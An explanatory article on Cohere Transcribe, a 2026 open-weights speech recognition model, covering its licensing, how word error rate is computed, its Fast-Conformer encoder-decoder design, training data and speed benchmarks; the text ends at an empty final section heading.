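# Cohere Transcribe: the open-source speech recognition model of March 2026

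## What Cohere released and how speech recognition is scored

Cohere Transcribe is an automatic speech recognition (ASR) model, a program that turns recorded speech into text. The Canadian company Cohere released it on 26 March 2026 under the full name cohere-transcribe-03-2026. It has 2 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, and covers 14 languages: English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Greek, Dutch, Polish, Arabic, Vietnamese, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In its announcement, Cohere (2026) called Transcribe its first audio model and reported that it ranked first on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognition systems, with an average word error rate of 5.42 percent. Cohere released two successors, Transcribe 2 and Transcribe 2 Nano, on 7 December 2026.

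### The company and its reasons

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in 2019, and its headquarters are in Toronto. It sells large language models, AI that reads and writes text, to businesses and governments, especially banks, hospitals and other customers with strict data rules. It has built North around these models, a workplace platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. In September 2026 Cohere signed a merger agreement with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. If regulators approve, the combined firm will keep the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

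Much of a company's information is in recordings of calls and meetings, which a text model cannot process. Cassie Cao, the Cohere product manager responsible for Transcribe, gave roughly this reason for the model in BetaKit's *Q&A*, saying that organisations process large volumes of audio every day and that customers wanted accuracy with several speakers, varied accents and background noise. Cao named meeting notes as a target use and said Cohere was working to bring Transcribe into North, without giving a date. Asked about Granola, an app that writes meeting notes, Cao said such companies do not train their own models from scratch and might end up working with Cohere.

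Cohere's product page, *Accurate speech recognition, built for enterprise workloads*, says customers can make recordings searchable, produce transcripts of calls and training sessions for audit and analysis, or trigger automated workflows with speech. *Cohere Releases Cohere Transcribe*, a report in the trade magazine Speech Technology, describes the purpose more narrowly, as note-taking and speech analysis. The March model supplies only the words, with no speaker labels or timestamps.

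### What "open source" covers

Cohere describes Transcribe as open source, and its documentation uses the phrase "open source research release". The Apache 2.0 licence, a standard permissive licence, allows anyone to download, run and alter the model and build commercial products on it without paying Cohere. The weights (the trained parameters) are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and the code needed to run them is also public. Cohere supports the model in two open-source libraries, recommending transformers for processing stored files and vLLM for a server that handles many requests at once. It also contributed its improvements for speech models to vLLM.

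Cohere trained the model on 500,000 hours of recordings paired with transcripts, plus some synthetic data. It has published neither the recordings nor the internal pipeline that cleaned them, and it calls its methods for balancing the mixture proprietary. When BetaKit asked what data Cohere had used, Cao declined to say much. "Open weights", a term Cohere's product page also uses, is therefore more exact than "open source", because outsiders can run the model and retrain it for a special purpose but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Cohere reports that it checked the training data for recordings that also appear in public tests, but nobody without the data can repeat the check. The training data is the most important thing missing from the release, because the model's main claim to attention is its score on public tests.

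There are three ways to use the model. One is to download it, although Cohere's entry in the Hugging Face catalogue for Dell hardware marks the model as gated, so users there must request access first. A third-party conversion on Hugging Face, *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026*, takes up 4.14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and uses about 5.1 gigabytes of memory when running. A compressed version needs about half that memory. An ordinary graphics card can hold either, which matters to a hospital or law firm that wants to keep its recordings on site.

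Cohere hosts the model for the other two ways of using it. Its free API, which lets other programs send audio to the model, limits the number of requests and accepts files of up to 25 megabytes. Uncompressed speech at the model's sampling rate reaches that size in about 13 minutes, so a recording of an hour-long meeting must be compressed or split. For regular business use, Cohere sells Model Vault, a private hosted copy of the model. It charges for each hour that a copy runs, not by the minute of audio, and offers discounts for longer commitments.

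### Counting errors

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). The evaluator takes a reference transcript, which the test treats as correct, lines up the program's output against it word by word, and counts three kinds of error. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a word left out, and an insertion (I) is a word that nobody spoke. With N for the number of words in the reference, the formula is:

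WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "nurse Okafor will call the new clinic at ten on Tuesday morning", which is 12 words, and the program writes "nurse Oakford will call the clinic at ten on the Tuesday morning". "Oakford" for "Okafor" is a substitution, the missing "new" is a deletion and the extra "the" is an insertion. Three errors in 12 words give a WER of 25 percent. A perfect transcript scores zero, but there is no upper limit because a program can insert any number of words. Hugging Face's *Evaluation metrics for ASR* gives the example of a two-word reference and an output with ten wrong words, which scores 500 percent. To score a whole test set, evaluators divide the total errors across all recordings by the total number of reference words, so a long recording counts more than a short one.

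The error count also depends on the rule for deciding whether two words match. Suppose the human transcriber wrote the sentence with capitals and a full stop, and the program's output was "nurse oakford will call the clinic at 10 on the tuesday morning". A strict comparison adds four errors: "Nurse" against "nurse", "ten" against "10", "Tuesday" against "tuesday", and "morning" with a full stop against "morning" without one. The total rises to seven errors and the WER to 58 percent, although the program misheard no more words than before.

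Evaluators deal with this by text normalisation, which removes differences of form from both texts before errors are counted. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports an average WER of 21.83 percent on the raw text of real transcripts. Putting everything in lower case reduced it to 18.15 percent, removing punctuation alone reduced it to 15.48 percent, and doing both reduced it to 11.29 percent. A fuller set of rules, which also replaced variant forms of words, brought it to 10.16 percent, so more than half of the apparent errors were differences of form. Two WER figures are therefore comparable only if the evaluators normalised the text in the same way, and a normalised WER does not measure whether a model puts commas and capitals in the right places.

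The rules used to prepare transcripts for scoring Transcribe's 5.42 percent error rate closely follow those that OpenAI wrote for Whisper, its own speech recognition model. They strip punctuation and capitals, turn number words into digits, standardise spelling and drop fillers such as "um". OpenAI's researchers developed the rules together with Whisper, and in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) they warned that the rules might be fitted to the model's peculiarities. When they compared the rules with an independent normaliser, they found little difference on most test sets. But on three sets of phone conversations and newspaper text read aloud, OpenAI's rules lowered Whisper's error rate noticeably more than that of other models. None of those three sets was used to calculate the 5.42 percent, and any remaining bias would favour Whisper over Transcribe, so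 this gives little reason to doubt Cohere's lead.

*The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) notes that the Whisper code, which the Open ASR Leaderboard also uses, does only basic normalisation outside English. A German transcript with "zehn" where the reference has "10" can therefore be marked as having an error, while the English equivalent would not.

Written Mandarin and Japanese have no spaces between words, so WER has no clear unit to count. Evaluators instead use the character error rate (CER), which applies the same formula to characters. Cohere reports CER for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and WER for its other 11 languages. CER penalises near misses less than WER does. In the sentence about the nurse, after normalisation, the misspelt name accounts for three character errors, and the missing word and the extra word account for four each, including their spaces. That makes 11 errors in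 62 characters, a CER of about 18 percent, compared with a WER of 25 percent.

RTFx measures speed as the length of the audio divided by the time taken to transcribe it, so a higher number means faster transcription. Transcribe's published RTFx of 525 means it transcribes an hour of speech in about seven seconds. That figure is for a data-centre graphics processor working through many recordings at once, and the model will be slower on a laptop.

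### What 5.42 percent means

Hugging Face runs the Open ASR Leaderboard with contributors from universities and companies, and at the end of March 2026 the leaderboard compared 86 systems on 12 datasets (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, *Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2025). Hugging Face staff check each model's test scripts on their own hardware and rank the models by average WER. The main category is English speech in clips of up to about 30 seconds.

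An average WER of 5.42 percent is about one error for every 18 words. At 150 words a minute, a common speaking rate, that would be about eight errors a minute and nearly 500 in an hour-long meeting. The error rate on an actual recording may be different, because 5.42 percent is a macro-average, the mean of the scores on eight test sets, each counted equally whatever its size. Those scores vary widely. The model scored 1.25 percent on clearly read audiobooks, or one error in 80 words, and 10.84 percent on company earnings calls, or one in nine. A business with recordings like the earnings calls should expect an error rate closer to 10.84 percent. The average also changes with the leaderboard. By December 2026, *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) gave the March model's score as 6.26 percent.

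WER also treats all word errors as equally serious. In the sentence about the nurse, the stray "the" and the mangled "Okafor" each count as one error in 12, but a reader would skip over the first, while the second could send someone looking for a nurse who does not exist. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) makes this criticism of WER in general and relies mainly on the entity error rate, the share of names and special terms in the reference that the program failed to get entirely right.

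Wei and Zhao (2026), in *KeyASRBench*, measured how much keyword error rates can differ from ordinary error rates. They marked the names, products and technical terms in ten hours of Chinese and English speech, mostly podcasts and discussions, and counted how often seven recognition systems missed them or added extra ones. One system wrote "Cloud Code" for the product name "Claude Code" in a passage where its WER was only 1.69 percent. Over the whole set, ordinary error rates ran from about 5 to 13 percent and keyword error rates from about 14 to 34 percent. They chose many of the clips because some of the systems did badly on them, which raised the error rates, but keyword error rates were still about 11 to 27 percent on a separate half-hour chosen without looking at any system's output.

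Transcribe was not among the seven tested, so this test does not measure its error rate on names. But the results show that systems with similar WERs can differ widely in how often they get names wrong. On the English half of the ten hours, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a slightly lower WER than StepAudio 3 ASR Max, 5.95 against 6.27 percent, but made keyword errors about twice as often. On the leaderboard in March, Transcribe led the next system by only 0.05 points. A buyer cannot infer from a gap that small which of the two will spell the clients' names correctly.

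In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) tested how well WER agrees with readers' judgement. They showed 119 people a reference transcript and two machine transcripts at a time and asked which of the two was better. The annotators were unanimous in about half of the cases, and in those they preferred the transcript with the better WER 75 percent of the time. For CER the figure was 86 percent. These percentages may not hold for meetings, because the speech was all clearly read audiobooks and the annotators saw only text. Sharma and colleagues recommend CER as the default even for English. That would bring scores closer to readers' preferences, but it would not help with names, since one wrong letter barely raises CER even though it makes a surname wrong.

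The leaderboard score is one of several kinds of evidence about Transcribe. Others include Cohere's technical account of the model, speed measurements, results on public test sets, and comparisons in which people chose between transcripts. Some tests use private, distant or noisy recordings, and some experiments check whether models have learned the mistakes in a benchmark's reference transcripts. There is also experience from using the model in meetings and call analysis.

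## How the model is built and trained

Cohere Transcribe has two parts. The encoder turns a recording into a sequence of numerical representations, and the decoder writes the transcript from that sequence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The encoder is a Fast-Conformer, a type that the chip maker NVIDIA developed. NVIDIA's *canary 1b v2* (2025) describes an earlier speech recognition model that combines a Fast-Conformer with the same type of decoder. Cohere says it chose "a conventional, well-tested architecture" and put most of its development effort into the training data.

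### From sound wave to spectrogram

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements. Transcribe needs 16,000 of them per second, so a 30-second clip comes to 480,000 numbers. Cohere's software converts recordings made at other rates, but it cannot restore sound that a recording lacks. A traditional phone line carries only 8,000 measurements per second, so it carries nothing above 4,000 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies.

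The software also averages the channels of a stereo file into one. Many call centres record the agent on one channel and the customer on the other, and averaging destroys that separation. A user who wants to keep it has to transcribe each channel as a separate file.

Next the software computes a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing the sound's energy at each pitch and moment. Hugging Face's *CohereAsr*, the documentation for running the model in the transformers library, gives the settings. Every 10 milliseconds, the software measures the strength of the frequencies in a 25-millisecond window. It combines the frequencies into 128 bands on the Mel scale, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly matching human hearing. It takes the logarithm of each band's energy because loud and soft speech sounds can differ in energy by a factor of thousands.

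The last step rescales each band to the same average and spread within the clip, so that a quiet recording and a loud one give similar grids. The 30-second clip is now 3,000 frames of 128 numbers each. None of these steps involves learned parameters. The procedure matches the standard one in NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for speech models, according to *Cohere Transcribe 2B*, a conversion of the model for other software by the open-source voice assistant project OpenVoiceOS.

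### The encoder

Frames 10 milliseconds apart are nearly identical, since a vowel often lasts 100 milliseconds or more. The encoder therefore starts by shortening the sequence, using small learned filters that slide over the grid and produce one output frame for several input frames. NVIDIA's documentation gives the Fast-Conformer's reduction factor as eight, and the converted model from OpenVoiceOS confirms that Transcribe's encoder also outputs one frame for every eight input frames.

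| Stage, for a 30-second clip | Steps in the sequence | Time between steps | Numbers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound wave | 480,000 | 0.0625 ms | 1 |
| Log-Mel spectrogram | 3,000 | 10 ms | 128 |
| Inside the encoder | 375 | 80 ms | 1,280 |
| Encoder output for the decoder | 375 | 80 ms | 1,024 |

The shortening saves a great deal of computation because the encoder later compares every frame with every other frame. Reducing 3,000 frames to 375 cuts the number of comparisons in each layer from 9 million to about 141,000, a factor of 64. The original Conformer, the design that NVIDIA modified, shortens the sequence only fourfold, to 750 frames, which requires about 563,000 comparisons. The drawback of the eightfold reduction is that each frame has to represent 80 milliseconds of sound, long enough to contain a whole short word such as "a".

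The 375 frames then pass through a stack of Conformer blocks. Each block combines attention, which relates a frame to the rest of the clip, with convolution, which relates it to its neighbours. Simple layers before and after these two steps process each frame separately.

In attention, the block computes three lists of numbers for every frame: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of frame i with the key of every frame j and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

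weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the sum in the denominator runs over all frames m. The new representation of frame i is the average of all the values, weighted this way. A frame 20 seconds away can count as much as the next one. If a speaker mumbles a client's name at the start and says it clearly near the end, attention lets the encoder use the clear version to interpret the mumbled one.

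Convolution applies the same small filter at every position. NVIDIA says it reduced the filter in the Fast-Conformer to nine frames, which at 80 milliseconds a frame is 720 milliseconds of speech, about the length of one long word. Convolution suits patterns that look the same wherever they occur, such as the order of sounds in a syllable. Attention could learn these patterns too, but it would have to learn from the data that nearby frames matter, whereas the filter covers only nearby frames by design.

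GitCode's *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026 (LLM-ASR)*, an adaptation of the model for Huawei's processors, lists 48 Conformer blocks, while another conversion, *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026 (ONNX)*, lists 33. The higher number fits the model's size better. The encoder file from OpenVoiceOS is 7.59 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, or about 1.9 billion parameters. A block with 1,280 numbers per frame and the usual proportions has about 39 million parameters, so 48 blocks would have about 1.9 billion and 33 would have about 1.3 billion.

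### The decoder

The decoder has eight layers and a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens. It starts from a prompt, a few special tokens that set the language and the punctuation, and then repeats one cycle for every token of the transcript:

1. Attention over the prompt and the tokens written so far gives the decoder the text up to this point.
2. Cross-attention connects that text to the sound. The formula is the same as in the encoder, but the query comes from the decoder's current position, and the keys and values come from the 375 encoder frames.
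3. The decoder gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
4. In the simplest mode, the software picks the most probable token, adds it to the transcript and starts the cycle again. It stops when the most probable token is a special one that marks the end.

If the decoder has written "nurse" and the next word in the recording is "Okafor", cross-attention should put most of its weight on the frames where the speaker says the name. The preceding text also helps, since a name is more likely than a verb after "nurse". When the audio is unclear, the text can outweigh the sound, and the model may produce a plausible word that nobody said. Cohere warns that Transcribe, like many models of this type, tends to produce words even for non-speech sounds, and recommends filtering out those sounds before the audio reaches the model.

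### Why the encoder holds most of the parameters

Cohere put more than 90 percent of the parameters in the encoder. Dividing the sizes of OpenVoiceOS's files by four bytes per parameter gives about 1.90 billion parameters for the encoder and 169 million for the decoder, so the encoder's share is 92 percent. The decoder's eight layers contain roughly 134 million of its parameters, and nearly all the rest are in two tables that link the 16,384 tokens to the vectors the decoder uses.

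This split makes the model faster, because the encoder runs once per clip and the decoder once per token. The encoder processes all 375 frames at once, which suits a graphics processor. The decoder must finish each token before starting the next. At 150 words a minute, the 30-second clip has 75 words, or about 100 tokens with punctuation, so the decoder runs about 100 times.

Many recent speech recognition models instead have a decoder larger than their encoder. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and IBM's Granite 4.0 1B Speech both start from a language model already trained on text. An audio encoder feeds representations of the sound into the language model, which writes the transcript. Transcribe's small decoder was never a general language model, as OpenVoiceOS points out, although GitCode's label for Transcribe, "LLM-ASR", suggests otherwise.

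A rough calculation shows the difference between Transcribe and a hypothetical recogniser of the same total size, in which a language model has 1.7 billion of the parameters and the audio encoder has the rest. These are round figures for illustration, not the exact split in Qwen3-ASR or Granite. The calculation assumes that the hypothetical recogniser's encoder passes on 375 frames, and that each parameter takes up two bytes of memory and requires two arithmetic operations per frame or token processed.

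| For a 30-second clip with 100 tokens | Transcribe | Recogniser built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use for every new token | 0.17 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Data read from memory to write the transcript | 34 GB | 340 GB |
| Total arithmetic, encoder included | 1.5 trillion operations | 1.9 trillion operations |

When a graphics processor works on a single clip, reading the parameters from memory for each token takes longer than the arithmetic. A data-centre processor that reads 2,000 gigabytes a second would need at least 17 milliseconds to write 100 tokens with Transcribe and at least 170 milliseconds with the other model. A busy server shrinks this advantage by processing many clips together, because it reads the parameters only once per step for all of them. Total arithmetic then matters more, and the two designs differ in that by only about 30 percent. A real system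 should fall between these extremes, and Cohere claims about three times the throughput of competitors of similar size.

Small decoders predate Transcribe. OpenAI's large Whisper model has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers. Distil-Whisper, a compressed version that Cohere cites as a precedent, kept the whole encoder and cut the decoder to two layers with little loss of accuracy. Evidently, most of the difficulty in speech recognition lies in interpreting the sound, and a small decoder can produce the text once the encoder has done that well.

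Cohere describes the choice as a trade-off, because a recogniser built on a language model is cheaper to train but slower and more expensive to run. Training is cheaper because the language model can already spell and form sentences, whereas Transcribe had to learn both from transcripts. Cohere pays the extra training cost once, and everyone who runs the model saves money, so the trade-off makes most sense for customers with thousands of hours of recordings.

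Accuracy may also suffer, though Cohere does not discuss this. At 150 words a minute, 500,000 hours of speech contain at most about 4.5 billion words, while developers train language models on trillions. A language model may therefore have learned to spell a surname or drug name that never came up in Transcribe's training recordings. The leaderboard scores from March are inconclusive. Granite made fewer errors than Transcribe on earnings calls, which are full of company names and financial terms, but slightly more on recordings of meetings.

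### What the model learns from

Cohere trained Transcribe from scratch, meaning that all the parameters began as random numbers. Training consisted of giving the model a recording, comparing its predictions with the correct transcript, and adjusting the parameters slightly to make the correct transcript more probable. The measure of error was cross-entropy, the standard choice for models that predict tokens:

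L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x)

Here x is the recording with its prompt, y_t is the token at position t in the correct transcript, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given x and all the correct tokens before it. A correct token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

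The loss rewards output that matches the transcript, even where the transcript differs from what the speaker said. If the transcribers left out every "um", the model learns to leave it out too, and if they misspelt a name the same way throughout, it learns the misspelling. A model could pick up the transcription quirks of a particular benchmark this way, and several experiments have since examined this possibility.

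Cohere trained the model on 500,000 hours of audio, less than the 680,000 hours that OpenAI used for the first version of Whisper. OpenAI collected its transcripts from the internet with fairly light filtering, while Cohere describes its own as "curated". Cohere has not explained how its cleaning pipeline works, but a common method is to transcribe each recording with an existing model and discard the recording and its original transcript if the two transcripts differ too much. This catches, for example, subtitles that paraphrase the speaker or transcripts that belong to a different recording.

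After several rounds of examining the model's errors, Cohere added synthetic data. The term can mean computer-generated voices reading chosen sentences, or real recordings with machine-written transcripts, and Cohere does not say which it used. Either could fix a specific weakness. For example, a developer who notices a model garbles account numbers can generate thousands of spoken ones, which is much quicker than finding them in real calls.

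Cohere also had to decide how often the model would train on each kind of recording, because transcribed English is far easier to find than transcribed Greek or Vietnamese. The best balance lies between drawing recordings in proportion to their number and drawing equally from all 14 languages. The first would have given the model little practice in languages with few recordings, and the second would have repeated the same Greek recordings many times.

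### Vocabulary, noise and prompts

Cohere built the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, finds the most common adjacent pair in a large sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size of about 16,000 tokens. A common word such as "meeting" ends up as one token, while an uncommon name such as "Okafor" may need three or four. Cohere drew the sample from the same kind of data as the training set, so the tokens suit transcribed speech in the 14 languages.

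Some characters, including many Chinese ones, are too rare to get their own token. The decoder can write these as bytes, the units in which computers store text. A rare Chinese character usually takes three byte tokens, which is slower than using a single token but allows the model to write any character.

A larger vocabulary would encode each transcript in fewer tokens, so the decoder would need fewer steps, but it would also enlarge the two tables in the decoder. Multilingual language models often have vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens. A vocabulary that large would increase Transcribe's decoder from 169 million to about 440 million parameters, and Cohere would lose much of what it gained by keeping the decoder small.

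To prepare the model for poor recordings, Cohere mixed background noise into the training audio and left the transcripts unchanged. The strength of the noise varied between 0 and 30 decibels of signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10 × log10(power of the speech / power of the noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the speech has a thousand times the power of the noise, as in a quiet office. At 0 decibels they are equally strong, and a human listener has to concentrate. Cohere specifies that the added noise was not speech, so this step prepares the model for sounds like fans and traffic but not for other people talking nearby. Cohere does not mention adding artificial echo, which would help the model handle recordings made from the far end of a conference room. The 500,000 hours of training audio may include real recordings with background speech and echo.

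The prompt specifies the language of the audio and whether the transcript should include punctuation. Cohere took the punctuation setting from NVIDIA's Canary models because some public datasets have lower-case transcripts with no punctuation, including Multilingual LibriSpeech, a large collection of audiobooks. Training on these transcripts without the setting would have taught the model to omit punctuation at random. The setting let Cohere mark each training example as punctuated or not and use both kinds. Punctuation is on by default.

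OpenVoiceOS found that Transcribe's prompt matches Canary's token for token. The code that comes with a retrained version of Transcribe on FriendliAI's *Dedicated Endpoints* lists the prompt's contents. One position is for the language of the recording and another is for the language of the transcript. In this format, setting them to different languages would request a translation. Other positions are for the speaker's emotion and timestamps, although the March model does not provide timestamps. Cohere seems to have adopted the whole format and trained only the parts it needed.

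Every prompt names a language, and the March model cannot detect which language a recording is in, so users have to know in advance. Switching languages mid-sentence, such as from English to French, is also a problem because Cohere trained the model on one language at a time. Cohere has seen the model handle some mixtures of English and another language correctly, but the model card describes the results as inconsistent.

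### The overlap check and what Cohere left out

A model trained on a test recording can score well on it without being good at transcription. Cohere has not said how it checked its training audio for test recordings, how many it found or what it removed. Comparing files byte for byte finds exact copies but misses recordings that someone has compressed again or cut at different points, and comparing the sound itself finds more of these.

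Even a perfect check for overlap between training and test data would not remove the advantage of training on recordings similar to those in the test. Cohere names Multilingual LibriSpeech as an example of its training data, and it also uses the test portion of that dataset to measure accuracy in languages other than English. This is normal practice, and the two portions contain different recordings. But they come from the same source and share a reading style and transcription rules, so training on one helps prepare the model for the other. Most of the eight English test sets behind the 5.42 percent figure also have public training portions, but Cohere does not say which of these it used.

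Cohere has also not published the sources of its training data, the share of each language or the amount of synthetic audio. It has not published ablations either, which are experiments in which developers train a model several times and change one choice each time. For example, an ablation could show how many more errors the model makes without the synthetic data.

Without such experiments, nobody outside Cohere can tell which choice made Transcribe accurate. The architecture is unlikely to be the full explanation, since NVIDIA had released a model with the same layout seven months earlier. But that model has only about half as many parameters and was trained on different data, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of size and data. Cohere emphasizes the data, along with the vocabulary and the training settings. That is plausible, because most of the development time went into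 the data, but the time spent does not show how much the data improved accuracy.

### Changes in Transcribe 2

Transcribe 2 and Transcribe 2 Nano, the December 2026 successors, keep the March model's basic layout. Local Model Watch's *Cohere Transcribe 2 (2B/450M) 音声認識モデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of Cohere's model card, describes a Fast-Conformer encoder and a light Transformer decoder. Transcribe 2 again has 2 billion parameters, and Nano has 450 million.

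The clearest addition is a pair of timestamp heads, small output layers that estimate when each word starts and ends. They reuse the encoder output computed for the transcript, so timestamps require no second pass through the encoder. Given a finished transcript, the heads can also find when each word occurs in the recording, which is useful for subtitles. Users of the March model needed a separate program for this. Faisal gives the timestamp resolution as 10 milliseconds. If the new encoder still produces one frame every 80 milliseconds, the heads must estimate where within a frame a word begins.

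The new models can also detect the language, although users can still set it. Local Model Watch reports that detection works with dialects and mixed languages in clips of at least four seconds. A setting that the March model lacked lets users choose between a verbatim transcript, with every "um" and repetition, and a clean one without them.

Faisal reports that Cohere attributes the new models' higher speed partly to a redesigned architecture, but does not say which parts changed. Cohere also credits a change in vLLM, the server software, that lets the encoder work on packed frames. Clips in a batch differ in length, and the usual solution is to pad the shorter ones with silence, which wastes processing time. Packing instead places the real frames of all the clips end to end. In March, Cohere used packing only in the decoder and kept some padding in the encoder, which does most of the arithmetic.

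Nano provides some evidence on the question left open by the missing ablations. Faisal reports that its English error rate on the December leaderboard is 5.22 percent, compared with 6.26 percent for the March model, even though Nano has less than a quarter of the parameters. The changes Cohere made to the design and training within nine months therefore more than made up for the smaller size.

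## How fast it runs and how it handles long recordings

Cohere kept the decoder small to make the model fast. The Open ASR Leaderboard measures speed as well as accuracy. Srivastav and colleagues timed the open models on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. They processed 64 clips at once, or fewer if a model would have run out of memory. Transcribe's published RTFx of 525 comes from this test.

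| Model | RTFx | Time for one hour of audio | Average WER, short English clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 3,390 | 1.1 s | 6.05% |
| Cohere Transcribe | 525 | 6.9 s | 5.42% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 418 | 8.6 s | 5.63% |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 280 | 12.9 s | 5.52% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 148 | 24.3 s | 5.76% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 146 | 24.7 s | 7.44% |

The leaderboard gives no speeds for commercial services, which run on their owners' servers. In the leaderboard's five other European languages, Transcribe was almost as fast as in English, with an RTFx of 491.

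Transcribe is 3.5 times as fast as Qwen3-ASR, 1.9 times as fast as Granite and 1.3 times as fast as Canary Qwen. Cohere's claim that it has three times the throughput of competitors of similar size is therefore true for Qwen3-ASR but not for the other two. Cohere also told VentureBeat that the model had "best-in-class throughput" among models with more than a billion parameters, but NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B is faster, with an RTFx of 2,730 on the leaderboard. Parakeet makes more errors than Transcribe, with a WER of 7.40 percent. Cohere's claim does hold in a narrower form, since none of the faster models is as accurate as Transcribe.

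### Why Parakeet is faster

Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 has 600 million parameters, less than a third as many as Transcribe, and its decoder is a token-and-duration transducer (TDT). Transcribe's decoder attends to the whole clip before writing each token, while a TDT decoder moves through the encoder's frames in order. At each stop, it combines the current frame with a compact summary of the text so far to predict the next token, if any, and how many frames to move forward.

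If a syllable lasts four frames, Parakeet-TDT's decoder can write its token and jump to the fifth. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Cost-effective multilingual audio transcription at scale with Parakeet-TDT and AWS Batch* explains that these jumps also let the model skip silence. Each step needs much less arithmetic than a pass through the eight attention layers of Transcribe's decoder.

TDT decoders are probably less accurate than Transcribe's, because each TDT decision depends on one frame and a short summary, while Transcribe's decoder can use any part of the clip and every token it has produced. The encoder has already added context to each frame, which only partly offsets this disadvantage. On the leaderboard, the best TDT model ranked tenth in English. The best model with a CTC decoder, a still simpler type that labels all the frames at once, ranked 34th.

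The decoder is not the only reason Transcribe is more accurate than Parakeet v2. Two other NVIDIA models, Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 and Canary 1B v2, both cover 25 languages and use a Fast-Conformer encoder, but only Canary has the same type of decoder as Transcribe. Parakeet v3 is more than four times as fast as Canary and still makes fewer errors in English, 6.32 against 7.15 percent. Transcribe's size and training data may therefore contribute as much to its lead as its decoder does.

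Parakeet v2's speed matters little for a single meeting. On an A100, it transcribes an hour of audio about six seconds faster than Transcribe but makes about 57 more errors, assuming 150 words a minute. The choice is harder for an archive of 100,000 hours, which would take one A100 about eight days with Transcribe and just over one day with Parakeet v2. Parakeet v2 is also limited to English.

### From a server to a laptop

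A full batch of 64 half-minute clips contains 32 minutes of audio and takes about 3.7 seconds at an RTFx of 525. A single clip takes more than a sixty-fourth of that time, because the decoder has to generate its tokens one after another regardless of batch size. A home graphics card also reads memory more slowly and does less arithmetic per second.

Even on an A100, the software makes a large difference. uv-scripts' *Transcription*, a set of ready-made programs on Hugging Face, includes a test on 33 hours of American radio drama from the 1940s. The recommended program took 12.3 minutes, an RTFx of 161, less than a third of the leaderboard figure. Episode length explains only part of the gap, because Transcribe reached 418 in the leaderboard's test of long recordings. The program's smaller batches, 16 clips by default, may explain much of the rest.

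The card in that test most like a home graphics card was NVIDIA's L4, a small data-centre card, on which the same program had an RTFx of 28. The L4 reads about 300 gigabytes a second from memory, close to the 272 of the RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming card. An RTX 4060 might therefore run this program at a similar speed, taking about two minutes for an hour of audio, but that is an estimate.

CJ Pais, the developer of the dictation app Handy, wrote a program that runs speech models on everyday computers. In *transcribe.cpp*, Pais (2026) describes testing each model on a laptop with an AMD Ryzen 4750U, a 2020 processor with built-in graphics. Handy's *model detail* lists an RTFx for Transcribe of 8.1 on the laptop's graphics unit and 4.3 on its main processor.

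| Hardware | Measured by | RTFx | Time for one hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, short clips | Srivastav and colleagues | 525 | 7 s |
| A100, long recordings | Srivastav and colleagues | 418 | 9 s |
| A100, radio drama | uv-scripts | 161 | 22 s |
| L4, radio drama | uv-scripts | 28 | 2 min 9 s |
| Laptop, built-in graphics | Handy | 8.1 | 7 min 24 s |
| Laptop, main processor | Handy | 4.3 | 14 min |

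An old laptop can therefore transcribe a day's meetings overnight, but the transcript of an hour-long meeting won't be ready until several minutes after it ends.

VentureBeat also reports Cohere's claim that the model is small enough to run comfortably on local graphics cards. The 16-bit weights take up 4.1 gigabytes, so they fit on common gaming cards, which have 8 gigabytes or more. Local Model Watch adds 20 percent to the file size for working memory and estimates that Transcribe 2, which is the same size, needs 4.8 gigabytes.

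Working memory grows with the batch. For each half-minute clip, the decoder stores a key and a value for each of the 375 encoder frames in each of its eight layers. With 1,024 numbers in each key and value, that is:

375 × 2 × 1,024 × 8 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 12 megabytes

A batch of 64 clips therefore needs about 0.8 gigabytes for this purpose, and the encoder's temporary results need more. An 8-gigabyte card can hold a moderate batch, but perhaps not 64 clips.

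The compressed version in Handy's speed test stores most parameters in about 8 bits each and takes up 2.25 gigabytes. A version at about 5 bits takes up 1.65 gigabytes. Handy's tests of both versions in all 14 languages showed no measurable loss of accuracy from the extra compression. The error rate rose most in Polish, from 6.15 to 6.34 percent, which is well within the margin of error.

Cohere's model card also links to a version that runs in a web browser, one for Apple computers, and apps for iPhone and Android, but gives no speeds for them. It reports that one independent program, nano-cohere-transcribe, processed 18 minutes of audio in 2.36 seconds, an RTFx of about 458. The card does not name the hardware, so this figure can't be used to estimate the speed on a home computer.

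### Splitting and rejoining a recording

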